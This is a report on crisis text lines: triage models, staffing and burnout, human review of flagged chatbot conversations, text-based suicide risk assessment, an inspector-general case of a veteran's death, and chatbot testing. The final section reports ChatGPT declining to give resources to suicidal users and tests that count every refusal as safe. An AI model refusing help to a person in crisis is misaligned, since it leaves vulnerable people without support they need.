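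The replacement was a model trained on the opening messages of texters whom counselors later rated as high-risk. It scored words and phrases by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. If a phrase appears in 2% of all conversations but 8% of high-risk ones, it is four times as common in high-risk conversations as expected, and its score is the logarithm of four. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model was 90.2% accurate, with 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the word list.

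The accuracy figure is weak evidence that the model can identify high-risk texters. If one texter in ten is at high risk, a model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. The fall in the miss rate is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could be a drop from 30% to 26% or from 10% to 8.7%.

By the end of 2017 the service had moved to neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the networks identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the service could answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. About one in seven people at severe imminent risk therefore went unflagged. The 86% is hard to judge because the post gives no false alarm rate, and a model that flagged everyone would catch 100%. The model was also trained only on people who stayed long enough for a counselor to file a report, so it may be worse at recognizing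 those who give up early.

These figures are about nine years old. Crisis Text Line may well still use automated triage. Its *Privacy Policy*, updated in April 2026, says the service may use automated processes to order texters by urgency. In Canada, the youth charity Kids Help Phone has used a priority flag owned by Crisis Text Line. *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) describes the flag as using 56 English trigger words, which is closer to the original list than to a neural network. The flag marked 13% of conversations as high-risk and 87% as medium.

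Moving one person forward in a queue moves others back, so reordering alone does not reduce the total time people spend waiting. The Chronicle of Philanthropy nevertheless reports that waits at Crisis Text Line also fell for other texters. A likely reason is that counselors no longer spent time reading the whole queue.

Opening messages contain only some of the evidence useful for triage. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) examined which features of Crisis Text Line conversations marked those that ended with an emergency dispatch. These features included mentions of a means of suicide, the police, depressed mood and anxiety, as well as the texter writing more than the counselor. No model can detect the last of these before a counselor has replied. A service could at least rescore people as they send more messages from the queue, and move up anyone who has waited a long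 time, whatever their score.

### What a missed case costs

In the example above, with 24 people waiting and 97 conversations finishing each hour, each place in the queue adds about 37 seconds to the wait. Moving someone to the front on a false alarm delays each of the other 24 by that much, or 15 minutes in total, and most of them are not in immediate danger. If triage misses someone at high risk, that one person waits the full 15 minutes, and could wait longer in a surge like that of mid-2024.

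A triage model should therefore tolerate many false alarms. Obadinma and colleagues' software illustrates the tradeoff, although it labels the subjects of whole conversations rather than ordering a queue. It gives each subject a confidence score and applies the label when the score is above a cutoff set by the researchers. With the cutoff at 0.5, it found 73% of the conversations that responders had labeled as being about suicide, and 75% of its suicide labels were correct. With the cutoff at 0.25, it found 87%, and 63% of the labels were correct. For every 100 conversations about suicide, the lower cutoff finds 14 more and adds about 27 false alarms. If each person delayed waits 37 seconds longer, two extra false alarms seem acceptable for finding one more suicidal texter.

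If the model flags most of the queue, the flagged texters wait almost as long as they would have without it. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows the flag, so a cutoff that works for ordering a queue would be far too low for deciding whether to send the police.

Flagging can make a large difference when the ordinary wait is very long, as one deployed system shows. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes software that flagged possible crises in messages to a US telehealth provider and sent them to specialists. In a month with 102,471 messages, it caught 98% of the crises, and about a third of its flags were false alarms. The median time for a message to reach a specialist fell from 9 hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. In a Stanford HAI article, Swaminathan, speaking for the team behind the system, argues that the clinicians who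 use it should choose the cutoff for flagging messages, rather than the people who build the model. This makes sense because clinicians know how false alarms affect their work, though the people waiting for help also have an interest in where the cutoff is set.

### The queue behind a chatbot's referral

People referred to 988 by a chatbot join the queues described above, and there could soon be many more of them. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help. If developers fix this, referrals will rise. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use the line, so the unmet need is large.

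A rough estimate of the added load needs three assumptions:

- 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI's 2025 estimate implies.
- A fifth of them, or 240,000, are in the United States.
- One in ten of those contacts 988 that week because of a referral and would not have done so otherwise.

That gives 24,000 extra contacts a week. In September 2025 the Lifeline received 672,947 contacts, or about 157,000 a week, so the increase would be about 15%. The third assumption is close to a guess. If one in a hundred followed the referral, the increase would be 1.5%, and if one in four did, 38%. Other chatbots would add to the total. But some people who would once have texted 988 may now talk to a chatbot instead, and if enough of them do, contacts could fall overall.

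The increase in work depends on how people get in touch. The table compares the extra conversation time with the total for September 2025, treating every contact that month as answered.

| If all 24,000 came as | Extra hours of conversation a week | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5,600 | 9% |
| Chats | 12,000 | 20% |
| Texts | 21,200 | 35% |

People who have been typing to a chatbot will probably prefer to keep typing, so the lower rows are more realistic. They are also where 988 has the least spare capacity.

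An extra 15% is manageable in itself. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contacts rose by that much in the year to March 2026, and GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) puts the rise in fiscal 2025 at 23%. But a change to a widely used chatbot could bring a year's growth in a week, in every state at once. Before the network began routing calls by location, its administrator estimated how volumes would shift and met with officials from the states that faced the largest increases. An AI company could give similar warning before it changes how often its chatbot refers people to the network, and could introduce the change gradually. The administrator would also need better forecasts, because its staffing dashboard predicted only calls when GAO reviewed it.

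The chatbot can make the wait less harmful by staying in the conversation until a person has replied. It could also tell anyone able to speak aloud that calls are usually answered in under 40 seconds. To give an accurate wait time for texts, it would need live data. State officials and crisis centers already see nearly live data on waits, but the public gets only monthly statistics, so developers would need an agreement to share that data with them.

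### Who pays for the extra contacts

Federal money pays for much of 988. Between 2021 and 2025 the government awarded $635.7 million to the network's administrator and about $506 million to states and territories to build up local centers. States are supposed to take over more of the local cost, but by March 2026 only about half had set aside money or created a dedicated source of funding. KFF counts 12 states that charge a fee on phone lines, often less than 45 cents a month. Centers already struggle to hire staff, and text services may be among the first cut if funding falls. Officials in one state told GAO that without federal money they would have to reduce hours and phase out answering texts and chats.

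The budget of the restored LGBTQ+ service allows a very rough estimate of the cost per contact. If its $33.1 million is meant to last a year at the volume of June 2025, each contact costs about $40. At that rate, 24,000 more contacts a week would cost about $50 million a year, and probably more if most were texts. Under current arrangements, taxpayers and phone customers would pay nearly all of it. If no one paid, everyone who contacts 988 would wait longer.

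There is a fair case for asking AI companies to help fund 988, since they decide how often their products refer people to it. A charge for each referral would reward companies for referring fewer people. A contribution based on a company's number of users in the country would avoid this problem, and the network could count on the money when hiring.

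## Recruiting, training and supervising the people who reply

More money shortens waits only after a service has found people to reply and trained them. Crisis Text Line and Shout rely mostly on volunteers, while the Veterans Crisis Line and most 988 centers pay their responders. Volunteers cost less, but each gives only a few hours a week, so the service has to keep training new ones. Paid responders get far more practice, but they also spend far more time with people in crisis. An AI company's software writes the replies, but the company still needs people to read the conversations that the software flags.

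### Volunteers

Anyone aged 18 or over can apply to Crisis Text Line, which trains volunteers online in about 15 hours over two weeks. They watch videos, take quizzes, practice in role plays and observe shifts, and the service runs a background check before they finish. An older Crisis Text Line recruitment page, *Become a Crisis Counselor*, listed 30 hours of training. The service may now teach less, or teach the same things faster. Shout requires 25 hours and warns applicants that not everyone passes.

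Both services ask each volunteer for 200 hours. In its *Policies and Guidelines*, Crisis Text Line asks for four hours a week in two-hour shifts, so the 200 hours take 50 weeks, and it encourages volunteers to do no more than 12 hours a week. Volunteers who are also professional counselors must use only the service's own method. This makes conversations easier to supervise, but it could contribute to the generic replies that LaForge's participants disliked.

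Keeping 75 responders on duty around the clock takes 12,600 hours a week. If volunteers each work four hours a week, the service needs 3,150 of them, and if each leaves after 200 hours, it must train 63 new ones every week. Paid responders who spend 35 hours a week on the line could cover the same hours with 360 people. If 18% of them left each year, as at the Veterans Crisis Line, the service would have to replace about 65 a year, roughly as many as the volunteer service trains in a week.

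Training one volunteer costs $1,008, according to an undated listing from Crisis Text Line. That is about $5 per hour of service if the volunteer completes the 200-hour commitment, and about $20 if they leave after 50 hours. These figures exclude the cost of paid supervisors.

Those supervisors matter because a volunteer sees few emergencies. Someone who takes one 45-minute conversation at a time will have about 267 conversations in 200 hours. At Shout's rate of roughly 1.3%, three or four will lead to an emergency intervention. In its job advertisement *Crisis Counselor Supervisor (Full-Time)*, Crisis Text Line asks for at least three years of professional crisis work and offers $54,000 to $56,500. The supervisor reads volunteers' conversations as they happen, gives advice, and handles emergency interventions when a texter is at imminent risk. Supervising is easier by text than by phone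 because a supervisor who joins late can read the conversation from the beginning.

### Staffing at 988 centers

The best figures on paid staffing come from *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, by RAND researchers Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, 2026). They surveyed center leaders between May and July 2025, and leaders of 159 of the 206 centers replied. About three-quarters of these centers employ only paid counselors. Nearly all the others mix paid staff and volunteers, with about 75% of counselors paid on average. Half of the centers have 20 counselors or fewer, and most of them also answer other lines, such as local crisis numbers.

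Of the 144 leaders who answered a question about ideal staffing, 71% said their center was understaffed. Of all 159 leaders, 89% had difficulty getting the resources to hire. These percentages suggest a more acute problem than the leaders described, because any answer other than "not difficult" counted as difficulty. Only 20% found it very difficult to get resources, and only 9% found it very difficult to staff for their volume of contacts. Leaders who need funding also have a reason to report a shortage. Still, the shortage is probably real, since NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis Workforce Shortages, 2023 and 2026* (2026) reports that states' shortages of crisis workers have become more severe since 2023.

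Recruiting was difficult for 86% of all-paid centers, compared with 66% of those with some volunteers. The two groups did not differ significantly in keeping staff, getting resources to hire or covering their volume. Matthews and colleagues tested 36 associations without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Four associations were significant, and the recruiting difference had the strongest evidence. The difference doesn't show that taking volunteers makes hiring easier, because centers in cities with many willing volunteers may find it easier to recruit anyone.

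How well volunteers do the job may depend more on their hours than on whether they are paid. Matthews and colleagues describe an earlier study of several call centers in which volunteers worked far fewer hours a week than paid staff. The volunteers were less likely to work collaboratively with callers at imminent risk and more likely to start an active rescue. In both groups, people who spent more hours a week on calls relied less on active rescue and more often reduced the danger. Practice could explain this, but better counselors may also choose to work more hours. If practice is the reason, four hours a week may be too little to stay skilled at the hardest conversations.

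Long hours also strain the people who reply. Matthews and colleagues cite research in which 18% of crisis line volunteers had moderate to high distress and 16% said they might leave. Counselors with personal experience of suicide reported more stress, depression and burnout than other counselors.

### Two conversations at once

The Veterans Crisis Line employed more than 1,000 paid responders when GAO audited it. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) examined the line's operations from October 2020 to September 2024. All responders answer calls, and some also answer chats and texts. New responders take classroom training, then answer live calls while an experienced colleague observes. Those who move on to chat and text take two more courses and are observed again. When the line expanded for the launch of 988, training moved online and class sizes grew from about 20 people to roughly 100, according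 to Government Executive (2024). Even so, 77% of the responders who answered GAO's survey said their initial training had prepared them for the job.

The line aims for one supervisor to every ten responders. It also employs "silent monitors", who review live or recorded conversations against 48 standards. A responder fails the standard on suicide risk by never asking directly, or by asking in a way that invites a no, such as "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?" Responders are trained and paid, but in fiscal 2024 monitors marked 19% of the conversations they rated on suicidal plan and intent as unsuccessful, compared with 2% of those they rated on empathy. In 2023 the line began publishing tips on the standards that responders failed most often, including a tip on plan and intent that September. The failure rate on that standard was 20% in fiscal 2023, 19% in fiscal 2024 and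 5% in fiscal 2025.

A chat or text responder may handle two conversations at once if demand requires it. Over the four years, 8% of texts and 12% of chats overlapped with another. Veterans abandoned 5% of overlapping chats before getting a first reply, compared with 2% of the rest. The average first reply to a text took about a minute when the responder had another conversation open, and less than 30 seconds otherwise. GAO also found more than 2,000 instances of responders handling three or more conversations at once, which the line's rules do not allow.

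If overlap caused the whole difference in abandoned chats, it led to about 1,400 abandoned chats over four years. But responders take a second conversation when the service is busy, and people wait longer at busy times anyway. Without the overlap, some of these veterans would have been waiting in a queue. A bigger worry than the delay before the first reply is that a responder might miss something in one conversation while typing in the other. The line had not studied how overlap affected the quality of its help. A former responder told Task & Purpose that he turned down chat and text work because assessing two possibly suicidal people at once seemed "stressful and unsafe".

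About half of the responders who answered GAO's survey said they felt burned out. Their detailed answers suggest a more specific cause than overlapping conversations. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement, excluding people who skipped it or to whom it did not apply.

| Statement | Phone | Chat | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have enough time to write up each contact | 66% | 26% | 68% |
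| My workload is manageable | 56% | 35% | 65% |
| My workload can make it hard to be fully present | 32% | 52% | 36% |
| I feel burned out | 53% | 46% | 37% |

Chat responders had by far the heaviest workload, while text responders were about as comfortable as phone responders, or more so, so typing to people in crisis is probably not what wears responders out. Chats overlapped more often than texts, and responders said the software gave some many chats and others almost none. On one day in April or May 2024, one responder handled 29 chats while five colleagues handled one each.

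The burnout row is harder to interpret because everyone answered the question about phones, but only chat and text responders, who also work on the phones, answered the other questions. Only 51% of responders returned the survey, so people with complaints may be overrepresented, or the most exhausted may not have replied.

### What the agency changed

The Department of Veterans Affairs agreed with all of GAO's recommendations. By January 2026, according to GAO, the line had a better model for predicting how many chat and text responders it needs. Responders can now tell a supervisor that a conversation needs their full attention and that they can't take a second one. The long-term goal is for fewer than 5% of chats and texts to overlap. Officials did not act on one complaint, which was about the rule that responders write their notes while still chatting. They reasoned that people usually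 take two to five minutes to reply, which leaves time to write.

Overlap did fall, to 5% for texts and 7% for chats in fiscal 2025, GAO reported in August 2026. According to the same briefing, responders answered 89% of chats that year, compared with 98% over the previous four years. Reducing overlap without adding staff would cause such a drop. But the line had also changed its chat software, and the rate is listed as 98% to 99% on another slide in the briefing, so the drop may be due to a change in counting or an error. Anyone who limits concurrency should also monitor the answer rate.

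Turnover among responders fell from 30% in 2022 to 18% in fiscal 2025, though officials said transfers within the department had inflated some of the earlier rates. They also said the line gives responders time for wellness activities when enough people are available, so responders presumably get the least relief in the busiest weeks.

Staff also need support after a death. Government Executive reports that in an inspector general's survey, only 72% of the line's staff knew about the help available to them after a suicide.

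One recommendation was still open in January 2026. In July 2024 the line withdrew its procedure for telling people, or their families, when its mistakes had contributed to serious harm. Lawyers and ethics staff had advised that the rule behind the procedure covered only clinical services, and the line is not a clinical service. The department agreed to work on a new procedure but had not issued one.

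### Practicing on an AI

Role play takes up the time of an experienced person, who has to play the one in crisis. At first, Crisis Text Line's trainees got one attempt at it. The service then built a program called Sherlock, which used coded rules to simulate a texter, gave immediate feedback and was available at any hour (Crisis Text Line, 2017).

The Trevor Project, which runs crisis services for LGBTQ+ youth, used AI to build the Crisis Contact Simulator, in which trainees exchange messages with an invented young person. Google supported the work with $2.7 million and the help of nearly 30 employees for six months, according to Hepburn's *Flight Simulators for Mental Health*. The first character, Riley, is struggling to come out as genderqueer. The Trevor Project later added Drew, who has a different history and level of risk, and kept staff-led role plays alongside both (The Trevor Project,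 2021).

There is little evidence that this made better counselors. Sam Dorison, who worked on the simulator, told Hepburn that trainees arrived at the human role plays better prepared and more comfortable asking about suicide. He now runs ReflexAI, which sells such simulators to crisis lines. The review *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence* found no details of the tool's effectiveness, though it reports that more than 1,000 counselors had trained with it. The Trevor Project says its training capacity grew from 120 new counselors a year to more than 1,000, but it credits a self-paced course, of which the simulator was at most a part.

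A better test comes from outside crisis lines. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counselors to two groups for a 75-minute online practice session. Both groups typed to AI-simulated patients, whose behavior was designed with help from experienced counselors. One group also got written feedback on its replies from a second AI model, trained on experts' comments. The feedback pointed out strengths and missed opportunities, explained why they mattered and suggested alternative wording.

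The group that received feedback improved by about a third of a standard deviation at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. The group that only practiced did not improve at either, and its empathy fell by half a standard deviation. By the end, the feedback group scored 0.72 standard deviations higher in empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group was more empathetic than about three-quarters of the people who only practiced.

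Louie and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The simulated patients pushed back when a counselor offered solutions too early, and both groups learned to offer fewer. But the patients reacted much the same to warm and cold replies, so people without feedback had no reason to stay warm. A realistic simulator can therefore still teach a bad habit if it doesn't respond to what matters most.

The novices in the study talked only with simulated patients, and software scored the conversations, so the results don't show that anyone in distress got better help. The study also covered a single session, and the patients were generally not in a suicidal crisis. Still, it measured what the novices did, which most evaluations don't. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), which concerns a simulated child for training child helpline counselors, describes an earlier trial in which practice with an AI patient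 made trainees feel more knowledgeable and confident. Confidence is weak evidence of skill, because novices often misjudge how well they are doing.

### The people who read flagged conversations

Human reviewers are employees or contractors of an AI company who read flagged conversations and decide whether to act, for instance by alerting someone. Unlike a chatbot, they tire and can handle only a limited number of conversations, so even a well-run system could need many of them. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implies 1.2 million suicidal users a week. If software passed one in ten of these cases to a reviewer and each took five minutes to read, the company would need about 330 reviewers, each reading for 30 hours a week, to cover the 10,000 hours of reading. At the Veterans Crisis Line's ratio, they would need 33 supervisors. If software passed on only one case in a hundred, 33 reviewers might be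 enough, but the system would then depend almost entirely on how accurately the software selected cases.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of any company's staff, but they show why "we have human review" is an incomplete answer. With 33 reviewers, about six would be reading at any moment, and they would have to cover every language and time zone the product serves. If a surge or a software change doubled the number of flags, users would be in the same kind of queue that 988 has, but they might not know they were waiting.

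Reading conversations may also be harder on people than replying, in one way. A Crisis Text Line volunteer often sees the texter calm down by the end, while a reviewer reads only the conversations the software flagged, can't reply, and may never learn what happened next. The burnout figures above come from responders, so it's uncertain how well they apply to reviewers, but reviewers probably need at least as much support.

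A company could protect reviewers by giving each only a few hours of crisis material a week, much as Crisis Text Line encourages its volunteers to stop at 12. But if less practice leads to more active rescues, reviewers who rarely see a crisis may be too quick to call the police. A compromise would be to have a smaller group see these cases regularly, do other work for part of each shift, and have an experienced clinician to ask before they act. Like the veterans' responders, they should also be able to refuse the next case while the current one needs their attention.

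Reviewers need checking too. If paid, trained responders handled questions about plan and intent badly in a fifth of rated conversations, a company should expect its reviewers to make mistakes on the same subject. It could have a second person judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision, and include cases where the reviewer chose to do nothing, since those don't produce complaints that would reveal a mistake. Simulated cases would help with training, provided reviewers learn what they got wrong.

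Someone judging a company's arrangements could start with these questions:

- How many reviewers are on duty at the quietest hour of the week, and how long does a flagged conversation wait before one of them reads it?
- What training do they have, and how much of it is practice with feedback?
- How many hours a week do they spend reading about suicide and self-harm, and how many of them leave each year?
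- Whom can they ask in the middle of a decision, and what help do they get after a user dies?
- If a reviewer's mistake contributes to serious harm, does the company tell the user or the family?

The Veterans Crisis Line could answer most of these questions because auditors asked them and published what they found. It had no procedure covering the last one, even though it is a public service with a $300 million budget.

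## Assessing danger and planning for safety by text

A risk assessment covers more than plan and intent, which responders at the Veterans Crisis Line often handled badly. A responder also has to learn whether the person has already acted, what means are within reach, who is nearby and what might hold them back. Some of this is easier to ask about by text, but much of it is harder to check.

### What to ask, and when

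The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires responders to ask about suicide in every conversation. A companion guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, gives two questions, which responders may put in their own words:

- Has the person had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?
- Has the person taken any action to harm themselves today?

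Responders working by text should ask both questions within roughly the first five to seven messages, because someone who has already acted may need help before the conversation continues. Asking about the past few days also lets people start with an earlier thought if they aren't ready to talk about tonight.

If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the responder must explore desire (wanting to die), intent (meaning to act), capability (being able to act, for instance because means are at hand) and buffers (whatever keeps the person from acting). The risk is imminent if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone intervenes.

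Crisis Text Line (2020) described a similar sequence of questions, ending with whether the person expects to act within 24 to 48 hours. Counseling Today (2021) reports that the service's responders first build trust and explain that they ask everyone, then ask plainly: "Do you have thoughts about ending your life?" Some of the young adults whom LaForge and colleagues interviewed felt rushed through their conversations, so building trust first may be worthwhile, but it also means responders find out later if someone has already acted.

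*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* notes that guidelines suggest asking at least three risk questions, but that crisis services vary widely in how closely they follow this guidance.

The safety plan is based on the person's answers. In the 988 guide, it also includes distractions and professional supports. The plan is mainly for the hours after the conversation and for later crises. If the person has lethal means within reach now, the responder has to deal with that first.

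### What text hides and what it brings out

Responders working by text can't hear crying, slurred speech, breathing, or another person in the room, as they could on the phone. In *Exploring Mental Health Professionals' Perspectives of Text-Based Online Counseling Effectiveness*, six of nine professionals described difficulties assessing people entirely by text, which they said took longer.

Silence is the hardest thing to interpret by text. One of LaForge and colleagues' participants liked texting because a pause on the phone is more easily taken as a sign that something is wrong. This makes pausing easier for the texter, but it removes a warning sign for the responder. Someone who stops replying may have fallen asleep, lost their connection, been interrupted by a parent, or come to harm, and the responder can't tell which from the screen.

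Text can also make people more candid. Several participants found suicidal thoughts easier to type than to say. For some young people, a call is dangerous if a parent overhears it. *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* cites work with Crisis Text Line in which young people often reported that abuse got worse when their parents discovered they had sought help.

LaForge and colleagues found signs that texters use the time texting gives them to think to adjust how much they reveal, so that they get the support they want without bringing in the police or an ambulance. A calm, well-worded denial is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a responder should be ready to ask again later.

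The written record partly makes up for what text hides. Unlike a remark missed on the phone, one missed in a text conversation stays on the screen, where the responder, a supervisor or software can still notice that nobody has answered it.

### Why nobody can predict well who will die

A good assessment can establish a lot about someone's situation tonight, but it predicts poorly who will later die by suicide, partly because suicide is rare. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. The algorithms flagged 45% to 82% of the people who went on to have either outcome and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of everyone else. When an outcome is rare, error rates like these mean that most of the people flagged will not go on to have it.

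Suppose an algorithm flags half of the people who will die and 5% of those who won't. If 10 people in 100,000 will die, it flags 5 of them along with about 5,000 others, so about 0.1% of the people it flags will die. If 2,000 in 100,000 will die, that share rises to about 17%. The review gives the same figures for populations where the outcome is rare and moderately common. In both cases, the algorithm misses half of the people who will die.

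Clinical judgment has the same problem. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for AI companies and mental health organizations, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center. He estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* reports that four of every five people in contact with UK mental health services who die by suicide were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. The ratings could still be informative. If, hypothetically, 95% of all patients were rated low or no risk, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their death rate would be nearly five times that of the rest. But a service that acted only on the higher ratings would miss most of the people who die.

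Ratings also go out of date quickly. NHS England warns that suicidal impulses can shift in minutes, and Saltz and Leibowicz describe people moving toward crisis and back within a single conversation.

### Whether to sort people by risk at all

In guidance published in April 2025, NHS England calls fixed risk levels "unacceptable" and says clinicians should work out with each patient what is making them unsafe and what would help. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025) welcomed the change, though the psychiatrist it quoted had contributed to the guidance. One argument against risk levels is that someone labeled low-risk may be sent away, while someone labeled high-risk may be put through coercive care after the danger has passed.

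Standard risk levels give professionals a shared vocabulary when they hand over a patient, and help a crisis service decide whom to answer first. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs asked the Veterans Crisis Line to match its risk levels to the department's, because mismatched terms may confuse responders about what to do next. The line had done so by August 2024.

The English objection seems right about using a risk level to forecast deaths or to decide who deserves help. It is much weaker against a judgment such as "this person needs a supervisor now", which a responder can revise at the next message. A chatbot provider that keeps notes between conversations could apply this distinction by storing what the person disclosed and when, but omitting labels such as "low risk", which could falsely reassure a person or system reading the notes a week later.

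### A death after a long exchange of texts

One night in early 2021, a veteran in their thirties texted the Veterans Crisis Line and died by suicide within an hour of the conversation ending. The VA Office of Inspector General's *A Patient's Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement* (2023) reconstructs the exchange from screenshots a relative provided, because the line had not kept the texts.

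A week earlier, a psychiatrist had recorded that the patient denied suicidal thoughts and rated the immediate risk as moderate to low. The responder had six years' experience and now worked as a silent monitor, reviewing other people's conversations, but was covering a shift on overtime. This was the responder's only conversation at the time, so divided attention does not explain what happened.

| Time | What happened |
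|---|---|
| 10:14 p.m. | The patient texts the line, reports suicidal thoughts that day, and at first denies having a plan or intent |
| 10:30 | The patient describes a plan, with means at hand |
| About 10:40 | The responder suggests a breathing exercise |
| About 10:50 | The patient admits not having been "entirely honest" and describes what seems to be a trial of the method during the exercise |
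| 11:02 | In a last message, the patient reports having texted a relative a "hint" to start their usual safety plan |
| 11:29 | The responder sends a final message and closes the conversation |
| 11:40 | Time of death |

The inspectors found that the responder missed several steps:

- The responder did not clarify the preparatory behavior. After the admission at about 10:50, the replies suggested distractions, with no question about injury or current intent. The responder later told the inspectors that a confirmed attempt would have meant sending emergency services, so a great deal depended on asking.
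- Nobody assessed alcohol use. The patient had written about wanting to get drunk enough to go through with it. The responder told the inspectors that it is usually easy to tell from someone's typing whether they are intoxicated, but people can type clearly after drinking. The autopsy suggested that alcohol may have impaired the patient's judgment.
- The responder suggested moving away from the means but never confirmed that the patient had done so. The notes nevertheless recorded the means as "given to family member/friend".
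- A relative was close by, and the patient twice offered to let the responder talk to them. The responder did not take up the offer. The relative knew neither that the patient had contacted the line nor which means the patient was considering, and told the inspectors that they could have intervened differently.
- The conversation never moved to the telephone, although the line's rules required this when a texter would benefit from speaking.
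- After 11:02 the responder sent six more messages, three of them asking whether the patient was still there. No one phoned the patient or the relative.

The line's rules contributed to two of these failures. The line had no written guidance on asking about substance use until about two months after the death, although the inspector general had recommended such guidance in November 2020. It also told responders to close a text conversation after 15 minutes of silence. The inspectors judged that closing this conversation was consistent with that rule, given that the responder believed a safety plan was in place. An outside expert gave the inspectors another crisis organization's rules, which require staff to phone when someone who has discussed suicide abruptly stops writing without a safety plan or other resolution.

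A weakness of the plan was that nothing in it had happened yet. The patient would join the relative, the relative would secure the means, and the patient would go to bed and wait for a call from their doctors. The only step the patient reported having taken was giving the hint, and the responder did not ask what the hint was.

The evidence does not establish that a better conversation would have saved the patient. The inspectors concluded that particular failures contributed to the patient's continued access to means, but they and the outside experts already knew the outcome when they read the texts. The patient had also written reassuring things, including a promise to stick to the plan. Two of the three experts read the message from about 10:50 as describing an attempt during the conversation, and the third said nobody could really know. Their disagreement is a good reason to ask the patient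 directly what such a message means.

Text was only part of the problem, because similar failings had occurred by phone. *Statement of Julie Kroviak, MD* (2024), testimony to Congress by an official in the inspector general's office, describes two earlier phone cases, one involving alcohol and the other access to means. When the line reviewed seven of the same responder's other contacts, reviewers again found poor risk assessment and inaccurate notes. Nobody had monitored the responder's conversations for about three years, because the line had no process for checking staff on overtime. The VA OIG lists all 14 of its recommendations from the case as implemented, the last in December 2025.

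### A checklist for a person or a machine

A reader can tell from a transcript whether most of the steps below took place. The table shows which parts of each step a chatbot could do in the conversation and which parts need someone outside it.

| Step | What a chatbot can do | What needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about thoughts of suicide and any action today | Ask early, and again after each new disclosure | Emergency help if the person has acted |
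| Clarify any hint of preparation or an attempt | Ask what happened, whether there is an injury and what the person intends now | Medical care |
| Ask about alcohol and drugs | Ask about use so far and for the rest of the night | Staying with the person |
| Reduce access to means now | Suggest putting distance between the person and the means, and ask for confirmation | Removing or locking up the means, and checking that this has happened |
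| Involve someone the person trusts | Ask who is safe to tell, and help write a clear message | Reading the message and going to the person |
| Move to a voice call | Explain why, and offer to connect the person to a crisis line | A responder to talk to them |
| Agree on what happens if replies stop | Propose this while the person is still replying | Someone willing to act on it |
| Respond to silence | Send a prompt and raise an alert | Phoning the person or the agreed contact |
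| Keep an accurate record | Separate what has been done from what is only planned | Checking the record |

The first step includes asking again because the answers can change during a conversation. For example, a responder who asked the two questions on the 988 list only in the first few messages, at 10:14, would not have learned about an act that took place at around 10:40.

Asking about means, intent and plan should be the easy part for software, but therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* saw chatbots fail to do it. Software could also keep a list of statements that still need an answer. In the 2021 conversation, that list would have included the remark about drinking, the admission at about 10:50 and the two offers to involve the relative. The list could also prompt a human responder, who might miss one statement while replying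 to another.

A chatbot is much less able than a human responder to confirm what a user says. Both have only the user's word that the means are out of reach, but a responder can ask a colleague to phone a relative while the conversation continues. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* describes a German youth service, krisenchat, that has doctors and psychotherapists on call at all hours for its counselors to consult. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no colleague to ask. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots might serve as "gatekeepers", the term for ordinary people trained to ask about suicide, persuade someone to accept help and refer them to it. That role fits the left half of the table fairly well, if someone is available to do what is in the right half.

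Contacting a relative or phoning the person is not always safe. If a child is texting because a parent is violent, contacting the family could make things worse, and a ringing phone could alert the parent. So the responder should ask whom the person trusts and whether they can talk without being overheard.

Chatbots need to handle silence differently because their users routinely stop typing without saying goodbye. At the Veterans Crisis Line, people usually reply within five minutes, so a 15-minute silence is unusual. With a chatbot, the importance of a silence depends on what was unresolved when the user stopped. At 11:02 the responder did not know whether the patient was away from the means, whether the relative understood the danger, or what had happened during the breathing exercise. Any of these unknowns would justify alerting a human reviewer, but silence after someone has confirmed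 that a friend has arrived probably would not.

Even a narrow rule could produce a lot of alerts. If one in a hundred of the estimated 1.2 million suicidal ChatGPT users a week fell silent at such a point, reviewers would receive 12,000 alerts a week. They could do little if the company couldn't reach the person outside the app. The AI should ask for a phone number or a trusted contact when the danger first comes up, while the person is still answering.

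## Testing how AI chatbots reply to people in crisis

A developer can test how many of those steps its chatbot takes by sending it invented messages from people in crisis and grading the replies. Many early tests checked only whether the chatbot refused dangerous requests. Refusing is right when someone asks about suicide methods, but it does little for a person who says they want to die. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study in which ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for people with suicidal thoughts. That reply would have passed a test that counts every refusal as safe.

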